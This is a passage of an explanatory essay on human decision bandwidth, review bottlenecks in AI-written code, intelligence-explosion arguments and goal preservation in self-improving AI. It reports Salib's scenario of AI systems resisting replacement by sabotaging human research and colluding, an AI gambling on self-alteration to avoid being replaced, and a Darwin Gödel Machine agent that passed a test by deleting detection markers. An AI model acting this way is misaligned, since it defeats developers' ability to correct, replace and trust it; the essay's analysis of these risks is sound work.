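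2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. This corresponds to about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key and whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter for the task, so they need a task with a clear standard of success. They applied the same method to many others:

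| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects in a brief picture | 30–50 |

The results vary tenfold, so 10 bits per second is a rough estimate. Several of the results also come from world champions, and most people would score lower.

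### A billion bits in and ten bits out

The senses take in far more information than behaviour puts out. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a cell in the eye that detects colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. That is roughly 100 million times the typist's 10 bits per second.

Nobody has a good explanation for this gap. Part of it arises because people do demanding mental work one thing at a time. A party guest can't follow five conversations at once, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. But a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, so it is unclear why a brain with billions of neurons can't run many trains of thought at once.

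Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants, partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would not help, because he would still communicate at about 10 bits per second and could just as well use a telephone. Their best evidence is that people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their hands were the bottleneck, turning it should take much longer than studying it.

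*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that more electrodes would bring faster thought. An implant might detect a word that the user is only considering or has decided not to say, so the user still has to choose the word and confirm it before it counts as communication. Better predictions can reduce the number of confirmations, and Jiang expects real gains at first and smaller ones later. However, all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans that the body holds back. Jiang treats the size of any such stream as an open question.

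Existing brain-computer interfaces can't settle the matter because they are slower than healthy hands. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that let a paralysed person write 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a brain-computer interface.

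Someone who lives for 80 years and is awake two-thirds of the time has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. At 10 bits per second, that comes to 17 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister's upper limit, for a person who memorises at full speed for 100 years without sleeping, is just under 4 gigabytes. A cheap memory stick could hold either amount. Nobody works at full speed for a lifetime, so the true total by this measure is lower.

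### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times in 2024 that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said counting them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. In a 2025 article, Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the estimate counts only selected outputs of a task, while skilled movement and unconscious processing carry much more information.

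Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, calculated how much more. It took 14 groups of joints, allowed each one ten positions, and updated them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This estimate treats each joint's position as independent of the other joints and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Real bodies are far more predictable, so the true figure for these positions would be lower. But joints can take many more than ten positions.

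Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning may involve surprisingly little information. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop a somewhat different visual cortex, but the stripes only narrow the range of angles they see from 180 degrees to about 40. Learning this takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The example is too simple to represent everything people learn without noticing, such as how to ride a bicycle.

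Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes one decision, but dozens of muscles adjust to the feel of the cube as it moves. The decision matters more when someone directs a machine, because the machine takes over the movement. A measure that treats small differences in timing and pressure as noise misses most of a violinist's skill.

Speech gives a higher estimate, even without counting muscles. Christophe Coupé and co-authors (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits per second. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to talk faster, so the rates are similar. Zheng and Meister estimate only 13 bits per second for English at 160 words a minute. They argue that 39 bits per second is too high because it includes much of the redundancy of language, such as words a listener could have guessed from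 the conversation.

If the true figure is 40 bits per second, a lifetime comes to about 8 gigabytes instead of 2, and the senses still take in about 25 million times as much as behaviour puts out. A perfect implant might let someone write four times as fast as they type, but they could get most of that gain by dictating. The exact figure matters for the prediction that an implant would bring no gain at all, but not for the conclusion that connecting to a faster machine can't let one person make thousands of times as many deliberate choices.

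### Short commands and many people

People work within the limit by using a few bits to start a much larger process. Twenty bits are enough to pick one of a million stored programs. At 10 bits per second, that takes about two seconds, and the program might then run for a week. Instructions to another person work similarly. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal because both speakers already share a language, a history and a situation.

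When a user gives an ordinary program a command, programmers have already chosen the details that the user leaves out. An employee or an AI assistant chooses many of these details after receiving the instruction. The more a short command accomplishes, the smaller the share of the result that the user has chosen. Edsel Ford's trustees were free to choose many details themselves, because three typed pages had to guide decades of spending.

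Institutions also get round the limit by having many people work at once. A thousand employees can together make choices at up to 10,000 bits per second, but their director still works at 10, or 0.1 per cent of the total. She can set priorities and inspect a few decisions. The institution therefore amplifies what she can do only if the choices her employees make serve her goals.

### Amdahl's law and the slowest task

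Someone usually has to check the work or decide what comes next. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the whole. If a share h of the work stays at human speed and tools make the rest s times as fast, the overall gain is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share that stays human | Tools 10 times as fast | Tools 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast tools |
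|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast tools can speed up a job at most tenfold. This limit applies to a fixed job whose steps can't overlap. An employer can sometimes escape it by hiring more people for the human step, or by finding a tool for that step too. The growth since 1820 suggests that people escaped such limits repeatedly. If we treat the whole economy as one job, output per person could rise fifteenfold only if no more than a fifteenth of the original work stayed at its old speed.

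Economists apply similar reasoning to growth. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product works only if all ten steps in making it succeed, and each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The product then works 35 per cent of the time, and making one step perfect raises this only to 39 per cent. Later models by Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and others extend the idea to economies in which machines do some essential tasks and people do the rest.

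The task that improves most slowly comes to limit total output. Suppose an analyst's report takes an hour of calculation and an hour of judgement. The calculation takes 20 per cent less time each year, but the judgement always takes an hour. Output per analyst rises by 11 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent in the eleventh and 0.2 per cent in the twenty-first, even though calculation keeps improving at the same rate. By then judgement takes nearly all the analyst's time, so only faster judgement would raise output much. Research could be a slow task of this kind if ideas are getting harder to find.

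### Software companies and the review of AI code

Software development is a good test of these models because AI now writes much of the code and developers keep detailed records. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before adding it to the shared code. Developers then package many changes into a release for users.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

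Review became the constraint. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Given the growth in volume, this implies that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

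The main estimate by He and colleagues is a 46 per cent gain from AI use, after removing changes that affected everyone in the same month. The size of this effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so this is close to a best case.

A pull request is only one step towards software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the rest of the process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases. The four app marketplaces in the study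 had more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

Amdahl's formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the work stayed at its old speed. Commits rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold. If AI sped up coding by as much as commits rose, about 64 per cent of the work in a release didn't speed up. If it sped up coding by as much as lines of code rose, which was 17-fold, the share is 76 per cent. Neither commits nor lines of code measure coding speed directly, since AI may write longer code for the same job.

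Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model. If one stage produces A times as much as before while people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage produces 1 per cent more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. If σ is 1 or more, more code can raise output without limit. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for human work. At that value, if θ is 0.5, 2.8 times as much code raises the next stage's output by 24 per cent, and no amount raises it by more than 26 per cent.

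This limit is tighter than Amdahl's because it assumes that developers don't move the time they save on coding to later stages, though in practice some will. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from the same drop-off between stages that the model is meant to explain, so the estimate doesn't independently test the model. The number of releases also understates the gain if releases contain more improvements than they used to.

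Use of new apps has stayed flat, which makes a large hidden gain less likely, though this measure doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves. The flat use may also reflect another human limit, since users have to find new apps and make time for them. Both studies fit the slowest-task models well, but they can't show that human review caused the whole shortfall.

### Removing the human step

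The software company sent more of its review work to automated reviewers rather than keep human review at 89 per cent and accept slower growth. This eased the limit but also removed a check. A human reviewer can find mistakes in a change and can also ask whether anyone wanted it. An automated reviewer might notice an unwanted change too, but if its training was similar to that of the AI that wrote the code, it may share that AI's errors or aims.

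He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so there is no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects and problems that take longer to appear. It is also a poor test of whether changes serve the right purpose, because someone has to notice that a change serves the wrong one before reversing it.

The same thing may be happening in volunteer-maintained projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. Careful review takes longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than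 for human-written code.

A person kept in the process has to be able to keep up with it. A reviewer who approves 99 out of 100 changes conveys only about 0.08 bits per decision. The review can still be valuable, because one refusal may prevent a disaster, but the reviewer has to understand the changes to know which one to refuse. At the reading speeds Zheng and Meister report, a person who read for eight hours without stopping to think could get through about 20,000 to 32,000 lines of code, assuming 40 characters per line and code as easy to read as ordinary English.

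The pressure to remove the human step grows as tools improve. Suppose human review takes up a tenth of the original work. If tools double the speed of everything else, dropping the review raises output by a further 22 per cent. If tools make everything else 100 times as fast, dropping it multiplies output by 12. A company therefore has the most to gain from dropping the review when its tools are powerful, which is also when an unwanted goal could do the most damage.

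Companies can have people review some changes and not others. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at. A company could also have people review a random sample. If a reviewer examines 5 per cent of changes and always recognises an unwanted one, an AI system that makes 60 unwanted changes has a 95 per cent chance of being caught at least once, but a system that makes only one has a 5 per cent chance of being caught.

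## Where the precedent fits AI systems and where it fails

People have become far more capable over the past two centuries, although each person still makes deliberate choices at only about ten bits per second. Some writers use this history to predict how quickly AI systems will improve. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, did so in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, and each step is faster than the last.

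Chollet argued that civilisation already improves its own intelligence without causing an intelligence explosion. In his view, most of our ability to solve problems lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. He claimed that this self-improvement had produced roughly linear progress because it runs into bottlenecks. For example, as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. He expected AI to join this process without changing its pace.

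The software engineer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, gave the chip maker Intel as an example. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next ones. Yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant, and even keeping that pace took a growing research effort.

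In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding adds that a company like Intel is only a small part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, limited hardware and energy would soon hold them back. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible only if the whole economy can grow explosively too.

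Naam also offered a simple model. Suppose that designing an AI x times as intelligent takes xᵏ times as much work, and that we start with an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it. That AI can make a version 2^(1/k) times as intelligent as itself, which can make a further improvement of 2^(1/k²), and so on. The total improvement on the starting AI is

2^(1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + …) = 2^(1/(k − 1)), if k is above 1

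Naam used k = 2, by analogy with the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules. The steps are then 41 per cent, 19 per cent and so on, and together they only double the AI's intelligence. But the result is very sensitive to k. The total is fourfold if k is 1.5 and about a thousandfold if k is 1.1, and it has no limit if k is 1 or less.

Nobody knows the value of k for designing minds, and it might not be constant. The essayist Gwern points out that Naam's example of a hard problem was protein folding, and that the AI system AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately. AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures instead of simulating every molecule, so the difficulty of one method can be a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem.

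### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He rejected the claim that progress had been linear, because the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed that recent science had progressed at a steady rate, but blamed human bureaucracy. He also objected that feedback loops can run at very different speeds. A growing investment fund and a nuclear explosion both feed on their own output, but we can learn little about how fast the explosion will be from how fast the fund grows.

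Yudkowsky expects a faster loop mainly because human brains limit the present one. People exchange ideas slowly through speech, and each new person has to learn everything from the beginning. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* mentions an online experiment in which 1.2 million people jointly played a Pokémon game and took 394 hours to finish it, compared with about 25 for a single child.

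These examples exaggerate the problem. The players had to agree on one move at a time, while a firm can divide its work among people with different skills. In the experiments on group size, groups had an advantage on complex tasks. Copies of an AI system could still coordinate better than people, because they would not need to start by teaching each other what they know.

Yudkowsky also guessed that computers a thousand times as fast would make AI research at most five times as fast, while researchers who could think a thousand times as fast might make it 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, these guesses imply that about 20 per cent of the work would stay at its old speed with faster computers, and about 2 per cent with faster researchers. If he is right, Intel's history is a poor guide to what AI could do, because its engineers got faster computers but could not think any faster.

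Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the point more generally in a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. People had improved their knowledge and tools, but nobody had rewritten the brain that makes the discoveries. *Seq Rerun Engelbart Insufficiently Recursive* summarises his argument that Engelbart's invention, the computer mouse, made people more productive but not much better at finding further improvements. One could answer that nobody can design a modern chip without computers like those Engelbart imagined, so his tools did help to produce better tools, though slowly.

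Yudkowsky's premise is nearly right for the inherited brain, at least in recent centuries. It is less accurate for the developed brain, which reading and schooling did change. But learning to read changes a child's brain far less than developers can change a model's weights. The human record therefore can't set an upper limit on how fast AI might improve. It also provides little evidence about whether an AI's goals would survive such extensive changes, since people have never undergone them.

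### Salib's argument that an AI would hold back

People worry about AI systems more capable than themselves because those systems may have different goals. Salib argues that an AI should worry about its own improved version for the same reason. He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, and doesn't assume that it has feelings. The argument has five steps:

1. A more capable AI could have almost any goal, and for most goals it would be useful to gain resources and resist interference.
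2. An AI therefore benefits from an improved version only if that version shares its goals.
3. It can't ensure this by training the new version on its own original objective, because its actual goals may differ from that objective.
4. It can't reliably give the new version its actual goals either, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.
5. An AI able to improve itself would probably understand this danger before it could remove it, so it would wait.

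The third step relies on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, although half were useless.

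Suppose developers train an AI to make paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal into clips. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting clips from molten metal is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would score better on the developers' objective, but the original AI would regard it as a rival for the metal.

For the fifth step, Salib compares how hard three abilities are to acquire. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with different goals would be dangerous, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody knows how to make such a system reliably share their goals. He predicts that if AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, progress will level off at about human ability, at least if the AI systems can influence it. If goals were easier to control than Salib thinks, AI systems could improve themselves sooner, but people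 would probably also have learned to control the AI systems' goals.

The prediction depends heavily on who decides when to train a new model. At present, developers do, and they can go ahead whatever the old model's goals are. Salib suggests that capable AI systems might cooperate to stop this, for example by showing each other their code to prove their intentions, and might sabotage human research. Such resistance would slow progress, but it would be unlikely to reassure developers.

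An AI that expects its developers to replace it also has less to lose by altering itself. In the earlier calculation, altering itself was worth 150 to the agent if its goals survived and 0 if they shifted. Suppose the agent expects developers to replace it with a model that has other goals, so that leaving itself alone is worth only 20 instead of 100. The highest risk it should accept then rises from one in three to

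(150 − 20)/(150 − 0) = 87 per cent

The same AI that would wait if it were secure would gamble if it were about to lose its position.

### Whether amplification would be safer for Salib's AI

Critics have objected that an AI can improve itself without handing its work to a new kind of mind. It could get faster processors, run more copies of itself, or write narrow programs that have no goals of their own. The human precedent suggests the same strategy. Some critics add a further stage, in which the AI uses its extra capability to work out how to make deeper changes safely.

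Salib considers copies and faster hardware. Exact copies would have the same goals in one sense, but he thinks each AI's goals would probably be about itself, because training usually rewards a system for its own actions. If an AI wants to maximise the metal it bends, its copy will want to maximise the metal the copy bends, so the two will compete. Large groups can also act in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do.

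An AI could reduce the first of these problems by deleting each copy when its task is done, if the copies would accept this. But copies with goals about themselves might have reason to resist, and we don't know whether trained systems would have such goals. Developers can reward a group of agents for a shared result, but this makes it harder to tell which agent deserves the credit.

Salib accepts that better hardware would be a fairly low-risk improvement, but he thinks a large enough change in speed could alter an agent's priorities. A person whose mind ran thousands of times as fast as everyone else's would find conversation unbearably slow and might stop bothering with people. That person might have changed only how they pursue the same final goals. But we couldn't safely assume this, since living so differently for years might change what anyone cares about.

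So amplification is a safer route than retraining for Salib's AI, though not completely safe. He also replied to critics that the safest improvements are the least likely to transform what an AI can do. If he is right, an AI could keep its goals only by giving up most of the possible gains. How much an AI can gain with its weights fixed is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it.

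### An agent that rewrote the code around a fixed model

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built a coding agent that could edit its own program. A language model with fixed weights did the reasoning, and the surrounding program let it read files, change them and run tests. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive and had it make one change to its own code. The system then tested the new agent on programming problems and added it to the archive if it still worked. Because the archive kept many versions, a change that seemed unhelpful at first could lead to a better agent later.

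After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of problems from SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix faults in real software. On another set of programming problems, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The agents had found better ways to view and edit files, and had learned to try several solutions and choose between them. Many of these improvements also helped when the researchers used a different language model.

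This is about as close as an AI experiment has come to the human precedent, because the system became more capable while the weights stayed the same. In a separate test, the researchers asked the system to stop its model from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. The program around a model can therefore stop doing what the researchers want even when the model's weights, and any goals they contain, haven't changed.

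The experiment also shows why developers rarely improve only the tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that AI systems went from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench problems to solving nearly all of them in two years. Some of that gain came from better programs around the models, but developers also replaced the models several times.

### Anthropic's figures on AI-led research

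The report also measures how much Anthropic's model Claude contributes to building later versions. All the figures are self-reported, and Anthropic sells the product it is measuring. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI.

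Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the stronger model's results under weak supervision and its results with correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about 18,000 dollars. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

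Anthropic also looked at whether Claude could judge what to try next. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked several models to suggest a next step. The best model in April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the sample consists of human mistakes. Another copy of Claude also graded the suggestions.

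Even if we take the figures at face value, they mostly compare successive models. The 17-fold improvement in speeding up programs came from replacing Claude Opus 4 with another model, not from giving it better tools. Each model helped build the next without having to ensure that its successor would share its goals. The figures show no sign of the reluctance Salib predicts, but Anthropic was measuring output and did not design the tests to detect reluctance. Current models may also lack lasting goals that would give them a reason to hold back.

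A September 2026 analysis by Cunningham and co-authors concluded that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet self-sustaining. A simple calculation shows how this can be true even when AI helps a great deal. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce r more units. One unit from outside then leads in total to

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1

If r is 0.5, AI doubles the progress people would otherwise have made, but progress still fades if people stop contributing. The process continues without them only when r reaches 1. A large speed-up is therefore weak evidence of an explosion, though r may rise as AI takes over more of the work.

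### Six differences that matter for goals

Human history shows that an agent can gain enormous power while its inherited design stays nearly fixed. But people could not redesign their brains, so their history doesn't show whether an agent with that option would decline it. People readily accept the changes they can make, such as sending their children to school or taking drugs to concentrate. The option of retraining doesn't reduce how far amplification could take an AI, but it makes an AI, or its developers, less likely to stop at amplification when retraining offers more.

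An AI's tools may also have goals of their own. Founders had to worry about mission drift because employees, unlike ploughs or books, can work against them. Anthropic describes agents that now delegate hours of work to other agents. An AI that becomes more capable mainly by acquiring such helpers faces the same problem from the start, so amplification that preserves its goals may go less far than it did for a craftsman with better instruments. An AI could avoid much of this problem by using ordinary programs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly did, but it would then have to do more of the thinking itself.

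Copying spares an AI the losses that human institutions can suffer when one generation replaces another. An AI can run the same weights on thousands of computers and store them unchanged for decades. This should let it build a much larger organisation than any human founder could before the members' goals diverge, as long as each copy's goals aren't about that particular copy.

Identical copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of missing a harmful change. If ten people review it independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If ten identical copies review it in the same way, the chance could still be 20 per cent. An organisation of copies may therefore preserve its goals well but be bad at noticing when it has misunderstood them. Giving copies different instructions and information would make their errors more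 independent, but would also make the copies more likely to diverge.

Because an AI has no fixed limit of ten bits per second, it could choose more of the details that a human director has to leave to others. It could also check far more of its helpers' work, so amplification could go further before the AI lost control of them. This would help the AI pursue its own goals, which helps people only if those goals are good. Human supervisors can't keep up, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

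An AI's goals also come from training, so when developers retrain a model to make it more capable, they change the same weights that hold its goals. People's skills and values also depend on how the brain has developed, but every child inherits broad motives, such as affection and hunger, that may pull values back towards something familiar. Nothing comparable is sure to restore an AI's goals after a bad round of training.

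Amplification avoids that risk, but it also preserves any mistake in the original goals. The AI that collected keys seemed to have the right goal as long as keys were scarce. Better tools can reveal a mistaken goal, as extra keys did, by putting an agent in situations it never met in training. Its behaviour would move further from what its developers intended, even though its goals stayed the same. Amplification that preserves an AI's goals could therefore make it much more capable and still result in harm to people.

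An agent that insists on keeping its goals may lose to rivals that don't. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One relies only on amplification through tools and institutions, and its resources grow by 10 per cent a year. The other also retrains itself, even if this changes its goals, and its resources grow by 15 per cent a year. After 50 years, the first would hold only about 10 per cent of their combined resources. Human history offers few examples of this kind of competition, since nobody could gain an advantage by redesigning their brain.

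Competition would matter less if the cautious agent could grow nearly as fast as its rivals, or if it only wanted something they left alone. Agents might also agree to hold back, as Salib suggests, but they would need a way to verify that the others were complying. Without verification, rivalry limits amplification more than any technical obstacle to preserving goals, because an agent can know exactly how to keep its goals and still fall too far behind its rivals if it does so.

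### Institutions that could keep one purpose indefinitely

Every device for binding a human institution to its goals depended on supervisors who might be lazy or disloyal and would eventually die. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, could remove this weakness. They concluded that an institution run by such systems could probably pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

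Their argument begins with storage. Computers can keep many copies of a description of the institution's goals and correct any copy that differs from the rest. Suppose there are eleven copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being damaged in a given year. The institution compares them every year and restores the version that the majority agree on. It loses the original only if at least six copies are damaged in the same year, which has a probability of about

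462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 4 in ten billion

Over a million years, the chance of a loss is about 0.04 per cent. Parents have no comparable way to correct errors in the values they pass on.

A perfectly preserved text can still be vague, as Edsel Ford's articles were, so Finnveden and his co-authors propose preserving minds that understand both the words and the goals. An institution could store an early copy of its AI, run it again when a new question arose, and use it to check whether later systems had drifted. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider could force it to change.

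This answers Turgot's objection about supervisors better than any human arrangement could, because a stored supervisor doesn't grow tired of its job. But the original copy could misjudge a situation unlike any it had met, just as the key collector did. The argument also depends on someone having already learned to give an AI the intended goals. If no one has, the institution would preserve the wrong ones. Preserving goals successfully would also be dangerous, since later generations might be unable to correct even a mistake that everyone recognised.

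### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, makes nearly the opposite argument. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to keep them running. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, who will also have less power to object.

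This could happen without any AI seizing power. If every company replaces staff with AI because its competitors do, governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so they have more to lose by offending the companies than by neglecting former workers. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. Institutions could stop serving most people even if each AI system did what its owner asked and people still wanted the same things.

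The human precedent is usually about whether an agent's own goals survive as it grows, but people's goals have also shaped institutions, partly because institutions couldn't work without people. Tools that make an institution more capable may also remove that dependence. This possibility is easier to see with Engelbart's view that capability belongs to a whole system.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people's influence depends mainly on their usefulness. Many governments spend heavily on pensioners and disabled people who don't work, and owners can keep legal control of companies that employ nobody. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and still answers to voters. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and pensioners can vote and have working relatives who care about them. These cases show that laws and loyalties can outlast economic need, at least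 for some decades, but not what would happen if almost everyone became economically unnecessary at once.

The two arguments disagree about how well AI would hold institutions to a purpose, but both predictions could come true, one after the other. Institutions might drift away from people while companies and governments compete, until one becomes powerful enough to make its goals permanent. By then, those goals might no longer be the ones its founders chose.
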